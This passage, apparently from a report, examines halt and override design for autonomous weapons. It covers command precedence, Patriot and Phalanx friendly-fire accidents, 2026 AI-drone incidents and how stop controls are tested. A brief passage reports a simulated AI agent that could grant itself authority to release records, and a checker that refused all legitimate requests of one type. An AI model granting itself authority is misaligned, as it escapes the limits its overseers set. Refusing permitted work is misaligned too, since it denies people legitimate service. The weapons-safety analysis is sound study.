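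Oktenli replies that the enemy will attack the sensors anyway, and that leaving the weapon's permissions unchanged would not defeat the jamming because it "simply converts uncertainty into permission". The weapon should lose only the permissions whose supporting evidence has failed. A loitering munition might still navigate, track a target, relay data or return to a safe area, and even attack some kinds of target if several of its own sensors agree.

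This answer is convincing for the munition, which loses only one attack by stopping, but if the gun stops, the fuel store could be lost. The gun's commander has to choose a fallback that still protects the base before the jamming starts. For example, the gun might still be allowed to fire on radar alone over a fenced range to the east, where nobody can be standing, but need a clear picture or an operator's decision everywhere else. Jamming would then protect the enemy on only some approaches. According to the ICRC, users should understand how a weapon will react to spoofing and other countermeasures before they switch it on.

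False surrender raises a similar worry about weapons that attack people. If raised hands always stop the weapon, soldiers could raise their hands, wait for it to move on and start fighting again. Human soldiers face the same trick, and the law already prohibits feigning surrender to kill, injure or capture an enemy. The trick is more attractive against a machine in one respect, because a gesture that stops one copy of the weapon stops every copy with the same software.

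Designers can limit what an enemy gains from a false surrender without making the weapon ignore surrender. The halt can protect the person who raised their hands but let the weapon keep engaging others who are still fighting, as long as it can avoid hitting that person. The weapon can keep tracking the person, as Musandu's surrender rule requires, and alert an operator. If the person picks up a rifle and fires, the protection ends and the operator can decide what to do. A weapon with no crew on board can also wait longer than a frightened soldier could, because waiting risks only a machine. That argument fails when the weapon is guarding people, because waiting then puts them at risk.

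The imaginary gun has a version of this problem with signals that identify an aircraft as friendly. A hostile drone could copy the signal to make the gun hold its fire, but ignoring the signal would endanger the medical helicopter. It is better to use a coded signal that outsiders can't easily copy and check it against the radar track. If the signal identifies a helicopter but the radar shows something the size of a small drone, the software can keep holding fire and ask the operator, who has at most 25 seconds to answer once the drone is in range.

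## Who can override a halt, and which command wins?

If the operator decides that the object signalling like a helicopter is really a hostile drone, the gun can't shoot it until the operator lifts the halt. Engineers call the command to lift the halt an override, but they also use that word when a person stops a gun that is about to fire or is already firing. An "operator override" in a manual could therefore mean that the operator can stop the gun, make it shoot, or both.

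### Why stopping should be easier than lifting

Oktenli's reason for withdrawing permission quickly and restoring it slowly also applies to commands from people. A mistaken stop usually delays firing by a few seconds, but lifting a halt by mistake can kill someone. A design may therefore let one person stop the gun with a single action but require more before anyone can lift a halt. As with Oktenli's rule, this reasoning is weaker when a drone is already close to the fence.

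The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) recommends a similar imbalance between stopping and firing for uncrewed systems. Each system should have an abort function that puts it in a safe state. Firing should take at least two separate messages in the right order, each from a separate action by the controller, so that one accidental button press can't fire the weapon. However, the controller can be software, so a program in a command post could send both messages. The guide also recommends that a human operator always be able to take back authority delegated to an AI. These recommendations are advisory, and engineers can depart from them if they document their reasons.

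### Arkin's two overrides

*Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes two overrides for a robot with an ethical governor, one to allow an attack and one to stop it. In an interview with *Communications of the ACM*, Arkin compared the stop override to "a big red button." The operator can press it at the console without a second person or an explanation, and the robot immediately loses permission to fire.

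Lifting a prohibition takes much longer. The software shows the operator each constraint that the attack would violate, explains why, and adds any expert opinion on similar cases. The operator can also read the relevant law of war, and must tick off each constraint separately. Two people, ideally the operator and their immediate superior, then authorise the override with codes. The software logs the override and automatically notifies higher authorities, including military lawyers and international bodies. It keeps checking the constraints after the override, and if the attack still violates one, it warns the operator and requires a second pull of the trigger.

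Arkin and his colleagues allowed for lifting a halt because the philosopher Michael Walzer had argued that leaders might have to override the laws of war in the face of an "imminent catastrophe". They wanted only humans to make that choice and to take responsibility for it. They also wrote that designers might be wise to leave this override out, because the robot could then "only err on the side of not firing".

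That advice makes sense if every halt reflects the law correctly, but a halt can rest on a mistake. If the map still shows a clinic that moved last year, lifting the halt that protects the empty building breaks no law. Without a way to lift it, the crew would have to correct the map during an attack. The design partly allows for this by letting the operator remove one constraint and leave the others in force.

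The second code is a weaker check than it looks because the two people may not judge independently. An operator may find it hard to refuse a superior who wants to shoot, and both may be looking at the same incorrect display. If each person would wrongly approve one request in 20, both would wrongly approve only one in 400 if they judged independently, but deference or a shared error would raise that rate.

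Lifting the halt on the imaginary gun could also take too long. If three constraints apply, and the operator needs five seconds to read each one and two people each need five seconds to enter a code, the procedure takes 25 seconds. A drone that has just come into range reaches the fence in the same time. The procedure could still work if the operator began it when the radar first detected the drone, 75 seconds before it came into range.

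### When a stop turns into permission

Arkin and colleagues combined the governor's decision and the operator's override with a logical operation called exclusive-or, which gives "true" when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Let *G* be true when the governor permits fire and *V* be true when the operator has switched the override on. The robot may fire when

*G* ⊕ *V*

is true. If the governor permits fire, switching on the override stops the robot. If the governor forbids fire, the same override lets it shoot.

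This could go wrong if the override stays on while the facts change. Suppose the imaginary gun used the formula, and the operator spotted a helicopter before the software detected it and pressed stop. *G* and *V* are both true, so the gun holds. Two seconds later the receiver picks up the helicopter's signal and the governor withdraws its permission. *G* is now false and *V* is still true, so the gun may fire, even though the operator has pressed stop and the governor no longer permits firing. Because the formula alone doesn't prevent this, a careful programmer would require the two codes again at that moment.

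Separate signals for the two overrides avoid the problem. If *L* is true when two people have lifted the halt, and *S* is true when anyone has pressed stop, the gun may fire only when

(*G* or *L*) and not *S*

is true. Pressing stop can then never cause the gun to shoot. Arkin's team had not tried either override when they published the design. Their experiment covered only the briefing that an operator must accept before a mission, with an experimenter playing an inexperienced user.

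### What factories do

The International Organization for Standardization's *Safety of machinery* (2015), a standard for industrial machines, requires that a single human action trigger an emergency stop, and that the stop override every other function in every operating mode. The stop latches, so no start command works on the stopped equipment until someone resets the stop by hand.

Releasing a machine's stop button must not restart the machine, because a mechanic may have an arm inside a press when a colleague across the room releases the button. The release only makes a restart possible, and someone must then give a separate start command. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) on machinery contains the same rule, but it excludes weapons, so it is only a comparison here.

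The imaginary gun doesn't meet the factory standard. When its halt ends, it returns to searching or tracking and can then identify a drone and fire without another command. A technician clearing a jammed barrel could be in danger moments after someone resets the stop. To fix this, the reset should restore only searching and tracking, and the gun should need a separate command before it may fire again. The regulation does let automatic machines restart by themselves where this creates no hazard, but that exception hardly suits a gun.

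Another factory rule is harder to apply to weapons. ISO wants designers to ensure that nobody has to think about the consequences before pressing the stop button. Stopping a lathe usually spoils a part at worst, but stopping the gun may let three drones through, so a conscientious operator will hesitate.

Designers could reduce the hesitation by adding stops that block fire at one target or in one direction and leave the rest of the sky defended. But an operator with several buttons can press the wrong one, so the gun still needs one large button that stops everything.

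### Who may press stop?

If a machine has several control positions, the European Union requires that using one lock out the controls at the others, except for stop controls. Anyone at a control position can therefore stop the machine while someone else is running it.

The Department of Defense recommends that an uncrewed system obey one authorised controller at a time, and that it reject and report invalid commands. If programmers applied this literally to stops, the gun would ignore a stop command from a sentry at the barracks who could see a helicopter taking off behind the operator's cabin. The restriction is there for a good reason, because an enemy who could send the gun a convincing stop message could disarm the base. A wired button at the sentry's post would let the sentry stop the gun without giving an enemy outside the fence a way to do the same.

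### Three ways to rank commands

When several people can send commands, the software needs a rule for choosing which command to follow. It can follow the latest command, the one from the highest authority, or the most restrictive one.

Suppose two hostile drones come into the gun's range at ten o'clock, number 21 above the north road and number 22 from the east. Each is 25 seconds from the fence. Three commands arrive within eight seconds:

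- **10:00:00, the commander:** hold fire over the north road, where a convoy is passing, but keep firing elsewhere.
- **10:00:04, the operator:** stop all fire, because a helicopter is taking off to the east.
- **10:00:08, the duty officer:** resume fire in all directions. The duty officer ranks between the other two and doesn't know about the convoy or the helicopter.

| Rule | Command the gun obeys | Drone 21, north | Drone 22, east |
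|---|---|---|---|
| Latest wins | The duty officer's | Fires over the convoy | Fires near the helicopter |
| Highest authority wins | The commander's | Holds | Fires near the helicopter |
| Most restrictive wins | The operator's | Holds | Holds |

Obeying the latest command works well when one person sends every command, because that person can correct an earlier one. With several senders, it favours whoever sent the last one, even if that person knows the least. Network delays make this worse. If the duty officer had sent "resume" at 10:00:02, before the operator's stop, and the message had taken six seconds to arrive, the gun would still have resumed firing.

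The Department of Defense recommends processing commands in the correct sequence and considering an expiry time for every command that affects safety. Expiry suits permissions to fire better than stop commands, because the gun holds fire when a permission expires but can fire again when a stop expires.

Obeying the highest authority fits the chain of command, and the Department of Defense notes that a system may need a hierarchy of controllers. But the most senior person is often the furthest from the weapon and may be working from older information. For example, a commander could send a sensible order four seconds before anyone reports a helicopter in the area.

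The most restrictive rule can combine orders that overlap only in part. Let *A*, *B* and *C* be the sets of attacks that the three commands would each allow. The gun's permission state is then whatever all three allow:

*A* ∩ *B* ∩ *C*

If one order permits fire only to the east and another permits fire only at small drones, the gun may fire only at small drones in the east. In the example, the operator's command allows no fire at all, so the gun holds fire everywhere. This protects the convoy and the helicopter but lets both drones reach the base unless somebody lifts a halt. If the helicopter is clear by 10:00:14 and the operator lifts the stop at once, the gun has 11 seconds left to shoot down drone 22. It still can't fire at drone 21 unless the commander changes the order about the road.

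A second rule must specify who can lift each stop. If anyone can, the duty officer's "resume" cancels the operator's stop, and the latest command wins. If only the person who gave the stop can lift it, the gun stays stopped when that person is hurt or out of contact. A reasonable compromise is to let anyone authorised stop the gun, but let only the person who gave the stop or someone more senior lift it, after seeing the reason for it. The duty officer would then have seen "helicopter taking off, east" before deciding whether to resume.

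Letting the most restrictive command win doesn't settle every conflict for a loitering munition. "Circle", "fly to the safe area" and "destroy yourself" all prevent an attack, and none is clearly more restrictive than the others, so programmers have to rank them separately.

### Can a supervisor use a veto in time?

All these rules assume that a person notices the problem and sends a command before the gun fires. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, divide human control into five levels. At the first, a person selects the target and starts the attack. At the fourth, a program does both while a person supervises and can abort. Amoroso and Tamburrini would normally require one of the first two levels, but they might accept the fourth for weapons such as the Phalanx that defend places or vehicles with people in them. The imaginary gun could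 qualify too. Their definition of the fourth level requires that the supervisor be able to abort, but sets no minimum time for doing so.

The gun doesn't fire for the first 75 seconds. If the operator needs ten seconds to look at an object, judge it and press stop, that is ample time for one drone. If twenty arrive together, the operator can check only seven before the gun starts shooting, and it can fire at the other 13 without a human check.

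More time wouldn't solve the problem if the operator trusted the software too readily. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation without checking it properly. Patriot crews faced this danger in 2003, when their system classified friendly aircraft as missiles. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes an American delegation to the UN talks, which argued that an operator "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve strikes exercises little judgement, if any. The delegation was arguing that good automation can carry out human judgement better than constant button-pressing, but its point applies equally to an operator who habitually leaves the stop button alone.

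Witnesses have since brought this worry to Congress, warning in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Neither the arguments nor the testimony measures how often operators catch a mistake in the time available, which a commander would need to know before relying on a veto.

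Operators might stop using a veto even if they are fairly good at it. Suppose the gun selects 1,000 targets and ten of them are wrong. The operator vetoes half of the wrong attacks, but also 2 per cent of the correct ones. That gives five justified vetoes and about 20 unjustified ones. The operator has halved the number of wrongful attacks, but afterwards learns that four out of five vetoes were mistakes, each of which may have let a drone through. Most people would then become more reluctant to veto.

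Amoroso and Tamburrini would require weapons to give operators understandable information about what the machine is doing and why. This helps most if the operator can check it against an independent source. If the screen shows only the software's label, "hostile", the operator has no basis for disagreeing. A live camera picture beside the label would provide one, though it takes longer to study.

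### Ten drones near Bakhmut

A veto is useless if the weapon can't receive it. A senior figure in the Ukrainian defence industry described such a case in New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (10 June 2026). The source said a test two years earlier had used fully autonomous drones set to destroy anything in a given area.

Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) traces the claim to Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, and places the test near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut. Ten drones reportedly cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard AI and attacked without human input into the final decision. The journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) adds that they were quadcopters and that two Russian soldiers died.

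Kyiv has not officially confirmed the test. Ukraine officially says it doesn't field weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement, and it prohibits using AI in the final stage of an interception. The account rests on one named person from the industry that makes such drones. Small Wars Journal points out that drones without a link may leave no video feed or operator's log, so independent confirmation may be hard to get.

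If the account is accurate, nobody could override the drones, either to stop the attack or to continue it, once they had cut the link. Only conditions already stored on board could then have stopped the attack. The published accounts mention an area but no time limit or protected types of target.

A common safeguard might not have helped. The Department of Defense recommends that an uncrewed system return to a safe state after an "unexpected loss of communication" lasting a set time, but these drones reportedly cut the link as part of the plan, so the loss was expected. If the safeguard also covered planned losses, the drones could not have carried out the attack as described.

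A drone that can't transmit without risking detection could still receive and obey a recall order through a receive-only radio. But if an enemy jammed the signal, the drone would miss the order and carry on. Alternatively, the drone could require a regular signal to renew its permission to attack. If the signal had to arrive every 60 seconds, a jammed drone would lose its permission within a minute, and at 40 metres a second it would have travelled at most 2.4 kilometres. That protects people better, but it lets the enemy stop the attack by jamming, and preventing this is one of the main reasons for building drones that don't need a link.

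## What happened when weapons fired wrongly or stayed silent?

The story of the Bakhmut drones rests on one person's account, but military investigators have documented older accidents much better. In several of them, somebody could have stopped the weapon but didn't, or lifted a stop without realising what would follow. Two of the clearest cases involve the Patriot missile-defence system during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

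### A Tornado over Kuwait

On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile destroyed it and killed both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the Royal Air Force's inquiry, reports that the Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when their computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The symbol on the screen showed it coming straight at them. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They queried its identification transponder, got no reply and fired in self-defence.

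The stored criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were too broad. They covered the many types available worldwide, not just those Iraq was known to have, and a Tornado beginning its descent matched them. The software also treated the lack of a transponder reply as a sign of a hostile missile, so missing information made an attack more likely. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit.

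Waiting would probably have saved the aircraft, because the computer would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". This crew also had little outside information with which to check the computer's label. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

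American investigators emphasised the transponder. They found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement, according to the military news story *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned the Patriot or its crew's training or rules. Both findings can be true, since a crew can follow bad rules correctly. The British remedies dealt mainly with the aircraft and included a transponder check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of transponder failure.

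### "Bring your launchers to ready"

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders had Patriot units keep their launchers on standby. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who had worked on the system since the late 1970s, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that a unit on standby could stay in automatic mode but couldn't fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Commanders apparently wanted a second look at each target.

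On 2 April, radar interference produced a false missile track. Two batteries reported an incoming Iraqi missile, according to Central Command's summary, quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. The officer directing them from the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer meant only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for a ballistic missile that didn't exist, found a US Navy F/A-18 and shot it down, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

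The standby order had blocked the launchers but left the software free to attack, so lifting the block amounted to an order to fire. Under the rule for factory machines, resetting a stop only makes a restart possible. If the weapon had followed that rule, the officer would have had to give a separate, deliberate command to attack.

Patriot crews can also abort a missile in flight. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not doing so, because it judged that the evidence available at the time was sufficient. Hawley calls this hindsight bias and doubts that the crew ever knew they were shooting at an F/A-18. If they did not know, they had no reason to abort.

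The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, then barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to get permission, so the order in effect took the Patriot out of the war. No more missiles came, so nobody learned how much harm the restriction would have done. The order was still in force when Hawley wrote in 2017.

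The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, examined why the Patriot had been so prone to these mistakes. The system's operating procedures were largely automatic, which suits a heavy missile attack. In Iraq, however, the Patriot engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. If the software had mistaken one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of the "missiles" on the screen would have been friendly aircraft.

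The board wanted operators to have more control, which helps only if they can recognise a mistake. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that some of the necessary skills had "atrophied" after 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles. The Army later added more oversight of firing decisions and taught trainees to question the computer's classifications. But Hawley reports that the Army didn't lengthen training much, and that crews still made similar mistakes in tests when events didn't follow the script.

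### Three Phalanx accidents

In October 1989, USS El Paso shot down a target drone with its Phalanx gun during an exercise off the US east coast. The gun treated the falling drone as a continuing threat and fired again. Rounds hit the bridge of another ship, USS Iwo Jima, and killed an officer. The failure came at the assessment step after the first attack, when the gun should have stopped firing.

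The Phalanx gun on the frigate USS Jarrett was in automatic mode on 25 February 1991, when Iraqi forces fired an anti-ship missile towards the battleship USS Missouri. The Missouri launched chaff, a cloud of metallic strips that confuses radar. The Jarrett's gun locked on to the chaff and fired a burst, and four rounds hit the Missouri, two or three miles away. The Pentagon recorded no injuries. A British destroyer shot down the missile.

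An operator on the Jarrett could have overridden the gun, but probably not before a one- or two-second burst had ended. A halt condition that blocked fire towards the Missouri would have been faster, but it would have needed the battleship's current position, because a fixed forbidden sector goes out of date as soon as either ship turns. It might also have blocked fire at a real missile approaching from behind the Missouri.

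In June 1996, during an exercise in the Pacific, an American A-6 attack aircraft was towing a target for the Japanese destroyer Yugiri. The ship's Phalanx gun tracked and shot down the aircraft instead of the target. Both crew members ejected and survived. Investigators concluded that the Yugiri's gunnery officer had ordered the gun to fire before the A-6 was out of range. Waiting would have prevented the accident, and a software condition that withheld fire until the aircraft signaled it was clear would have enforced that wait.

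### Lohatla

On 12 October 2007, an Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun with two 35-millimetre barrels fired towards other guns and their crews during an exercise at Lohatla, a South African army training ground. It killed nine soldiers and wounded more than a dozen.

A military spokesman said soon afterwards that the computerised gun had jammed and then fired uncontrollably, and many newspapers blamed the software. After a board of inquiry, the defence minister gave the official explanation that the fault was mechanical and a small pin had sheared. People still disagree about the cause, and accounts differ on how long the gun fired. Early reports said it emptied its magazines of about 500 rounds, which would have taken about 27 seconds at the two barrels' combined rate of roughly 18 rounds a second. Later accounts describe one short burst, and 20 rounds would have taken only about a second.

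These differences affect what could have saved the soldiers. Someone might have cut the power within 27 seconds, but nobody could have reacted within one. A software halt could not be relied on to hold the barrels in place if a pin failed, and inspecting the pins would not have prevented the accident if the software failed. A metal stop that kept the barrels from turning towards the neighbouring guns could have worked in either case, as long as it was separate from the part that broke. The switch that protects the barracks at the imaginary base uses the same idea.

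### The gun that didn't fire

On 17 May 1987, an Iraqi jet fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at the American frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf. Both hit, killing 37 sailors. Iraq, which was then at war with Iran, called the attack a mistake. The Stark's Phalanx was on standby and never fired.

The crew knew about the jet well before the attack but regarded Iraqi aircraft as friendly. The first missile was in the air for about two minutes, and the crew recognised it only shortly before it struck. To use the gun, they would have had to switch it to a mode in which it could engage. They would probably also have had to turn the ship, because the gun was near the stern and the missiles approached from ahead.

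The Navy's investigators blamed the captain and the officer in charge of the ship's weapons that evening for failing to defend it, and the Navy removed the captain from command. The rules of engagement already allowed the ship to defend itself. The crew still had a sensible reason to keep an automatic gun on standby, since they were not at war and airliners and friendly aircraft flew over the Gulf every day. Standby protected those aircraft, but it also meant the gun was not ready when the Stark needed it.

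After the attack on the Stark, new American rules placed more emphasis on a captain's duty to protect the ship. In July 1988, the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of automation in air defence, includes the shootdown among its cases. Nobody can show that the Stark attack led to the shootdown, but the Vincennes' captain knew what had happened to a ship that waited too long. Commanders are likely to set weapons to halt less readily after a disaster like the Stark and more readily after one like the Tornado, and each change increases the risk of the opposite mistake.

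### Five minutes on USS Gettysburg

The best-documented recent case of a stop that came too late involved people more than software. In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg was defending an aircraft carrier in the Red Sea against drones and missiles from Yemen's Houthi movement. Its captain ordered an attack on what the crew thought were enemy missiles but were actually American F/A-18s returning to the carrier. Two aviators ejected from one jet before a missile hit it, and a second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind another jet.

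Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports the Navy inquiry's finding that, after a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us," the officer supervising the watch gave no order to break off the engagement, hold fire or cease fire "for almost five minutes". The cruiser had launched both missiles within about a minute, so only a very quick order could have stopped the second launch. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that people ignored or didn't hear calls to cease fire.

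An order to "cease fire" could have stopped the ship from launching the second missile, but only "hold fire" would have applied to the first, which was already in flight.

The ship's equipment for recognising friendly aircraft had failed repeatedly, and so had the data link that shared their positions. The sailors on watch didn't know that the identification system was down that night. As with the Tornado, the lack of an identification signal from a friendly aircraft looked like evidence that it was hostile. A display showing that identification wasn't working would have given the captain a reason to wait, because it would have explained why the two jets were unidentified.

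The Navy relieved the captain in January 2025. Officials told TWZ that the identification problem affected other ships too, and that the Navy had since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in the Aegis combat system and started 15 training initiatives. The Navy's public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), mentions poor joint training, weak support for the captain and a lack of cohesion, but not the faulty equipment.

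### Incidents in 2026

On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone with an experimental AI targeting system exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. The Insider reported the deaths in *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), citing the New York Times. *The AI drone that killed on its own* (Staples, 2026) reports that the drone's software had learned to recognise propane tanks and that investigators found no antenna in the wreckage. Without an antenna, nobody could have called the drone off after launch.

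A stored halt condition might not have saved the three people either. *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that the drone hit a wall before it reached the tanks. Software that checked for people around the tanks could have found nobody there and continued the attack. To protect bystanders, it would have had to check everywhere the drone might crash, which would rule out most attacks in a city. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) cites these deaths and the Bakhmut test as reasons for a treaty.

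American forces also lost four fighters to mistaken attacks in 2026, but we can learn little about automatic weapons from these incidents so far, because a pilot may have fired in both cases and neither account mentions a halt function. Three F-15Es went down over Kuwait on 2 March, and all six aviators survived. *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that people familiar with the matter suspected a Kuwaiti fighter. On 4 December, an F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz after what US Central Command called "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* (Slayton, 2026) reports that the investigation is still open.

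### What the record leaves out

These accidents show how a stop can fail but not how often. The sample is small, and most of the cases became public because someone died or an aircraft was lost. The Pentagon gave details of the Jarrett's burst in a study of depleted uranium, the metal in the gun's rounds.

Harmless failures attract less attention, even when they are informative. The Patriot targeted friendly aircraft twice in a March 2000 exercise, three years before it shot any down, according to the Arms Control Association's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*. Hawley had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992. An Army investigator later told him that his paper had predicted everything that happened to the Patriot in Iraq.

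Militaries also control what outsiders learn. According to one news report in the AI Incident Database, the findings on the F/A-18 took more than 20 months to appear. The Defense Science Board's full report is classified, and the Navy blacked out many of its conclusions about the Gettysburg. In December 2026 the Pentagon replaced the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting" (Schroppe, 2026, *Pentagon drops term 'friendly fire' in favor of 'incorrect targeting'*). Anyone counting these accidents will now have to search for both terms, and the two counts may not match because "incorrect targeting" could also describe an attack on a hospital.

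With so little data, how safe the Patriot looks depends largely on the comparison chosen. Its two shootdowns of coalition aircraft in 2003 made up 18 per cent of its 11 engagements, but involved only about one in 20,000 coalition flights (2 of 41,000). Neither figure is a failure rate for its stop controls. Calculating that rate would require knowing how often crews tried to stop an attack and how often they succeeded.

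Successful halts rarely make the news. Investigators found that the Gettysburg's crew had also targeted a third F/A-18 that night but didn't fire at it. That decision may have saved two more people, and it became public only because the ship had already fired at two other jets.

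## How can a halt function be tested before the weapon is used?

Testers can't learn from the accident record how often stop controls fail, so they have to find out before anyone relies on the weapon. They can prove mathematically that the control logic never fires the weapon during a halt, and they can run many trials. Engineers can also add a simple monitor that checks the complex software during use and forces a safe action when something goes wrong.

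### Proving that a halted gun can't fire

A proof needs an exact statement. Let *H* be true whenever any halt condition applies, counting a stop command as one. For the imaginary gun, the property to prove is

never (the gun is firing and *H* is true)

The gun starts in the off state, where it can't fire. An engineer then checks each of the five states to see whether the gun could be firing at the next moment while *H* is true.

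| State now | Could the gun be firing next, with *H* true? |
|---|---|
| Off | No. It can only move to searching. |
| Searching | No. It can only move to tracking, halted or off. |
| Tracking | No. It can move to firing only if no halt condition applies. |
| Halted | No. It can only move to searching, tracking or off. |
| Firing | Yes. It can move to halted, but nothing forces it to. |

The proof fails at the last row because the original design lists the moves the gun can make but doesn't require it to leave the firing state if a halt condition becomes true mid-burst. Proofs are valuable largely because they expose gaps like this. The engineer can repair the design by adding a rule that if *H* becomes true during firing, the next state must be halted or off.

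Even then, the original property is too strong, because software takes time to react. The engineer can prove instead that the software leaves the firing state within one cycle and can't return until *H* is false. If a cycle lasts 0.05 seconds and the machinery takes another 0.15 seconds to stop, a gun firing 75 rounds a second still fires up to 15 more.

A program called a model checker can do this by going through every combination of states and conditions. The gun's four halt conditions have 81 combinations, and the five states raise that to 405, which a computer can check almost instantly. Real control software also has timers, queued messages and many other variables. Thirty yes-or-no variables have more than a billion combinations, so engineers often verify a simplified model, or keep the halt logic small and separate.

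The proof covers only what the model contains. Suppose the gun stores a stop command in memory that is erased when its computer restarts. A restart would then make *H* false although nobody has lifted the stop, and the gun could fire without violating the property. The proof also wouldn't cover a maintenance function that fires test rounds without entering the firing state.

*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in software that checks an AI agent planning simulated medical evacuations. An independent program confirmed that the software's checks on timing and the order of events worked correctly in every test case. But three of the agent's functions could place a casualty's record in a location without checking that the location was permitted, and the agent could grant itself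 the authority to release a record. The team fixed both faults and concluded that even correct rules are fully enforced only if the checks cover every route to an action.

The proof also doesn't show that the sensor will recognise a person. *H* becomes true when the detector *reports* someone in the danger area, so the proof shows only that the gun stops after a report, not whenever someone is there. If the detector misses one person in five, that person is unprotected even if the logic is perfect. A gun whose detector detects nobody after dusk, as happened in some of the tests on search-and-rescue pictures, would still satisfy the proof.

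### Three thousand clean stops

Trials can test the sensor, the wiring and the machinery together. Suppose testers create *n* independent situations in which the gun should stop, and it fails to stop in each with probability *p*. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 / *n*

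If a gun halts correctly in all 3,000 trials, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 1 in 1,000, though the true rate could be much lower. A gun that failed 1 in 1,000 times or more often would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of passing every trial.

A single failure in the 3,000 trials would raise the bound to about 1 in 630. Testers would then need about 4,740 trials in total, with no further failures, to bring it back to 1 in 1,000.

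Small tests establish much less. Kekatos and colleagues' software blocked all nine attacks they had designed, but they calculated that its true failure rate could still be as high as 29.9 per cent. They then generated 400 randomly varied cases, a mixture of attacks and legitimate requests. The software again missed no attack, which lowered that limit to 1.8 per cent. The random cases also showed that the software refused all 33 legitimate requests in one type of case, a fault the hand-written cases had missed.

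Live trials of a gun are expensive. If each of the 3,000 trials used half a second of fire at 75 rounds a second, the testers would need 112,500 rounds. They will probably run most trials in a simulator or with an unloaded gun, but then the bound applies only to those setups, which lack the smoke, heat and recoil that might make a real stop fail.

The trials must also be independent. Suppose the testers press the stop button 300 times a day for ten days, and the likeliest fault is a connector that fails in damp weather. If the weather stays the same throughout each day, they have tested the connector in only ten conditions. Ten trials without a failure give an upper bound of 26 per cent on the failure rate, at 95 per cent confidence.

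### Rare situations and adaptive enemies

A low average failure rate can hide a high rate in one important situation. If a helicopter appears in 1 per cent of the 3,000 trials, only 30 trials include one, and the bound on the failure rate in that situation is about 1 in 10. A fault that shows up in only one situation in 5,000 has about a 55 per cent chance of not appearing in 3,000 random trials. Testers can run extra trials of dangerous situations, but only of those they have thought of.

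Enemies weaken the inference further because they can choose the conditions the weapon faces. Suppose the gun fails to stop under one jamming pattern in 10,000. Random trials would probably miss that pattern, but an enemy who discovered it could use it every time and raise the failure rate to 100 per cent. Testers can play the enemy and search for such patterns. If they find none, they have ruled out the attacks they tried, but they can't calculate a failure rate against a cleverer opponent.

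Testers need to count needless halts as well as failures to halt, since a gun that can't fire would pass every stop test. An enemy will usually gain more by making a defensive gun halt needlessly than by preventing it from halting. In Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense defines the goal as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels "while meeting mission objectives", and adds that this doesn't mean achieving the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets".

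### A small monitor over a complex program

A runtime monitor checks a few measurements while the weapon operates. If the complex software is about to take the weapon outside its limits, the monitor replaces the software's command with a simpler backup action. Engineers then need strong evidence only for the monitor, the backup action and the switch to that action.

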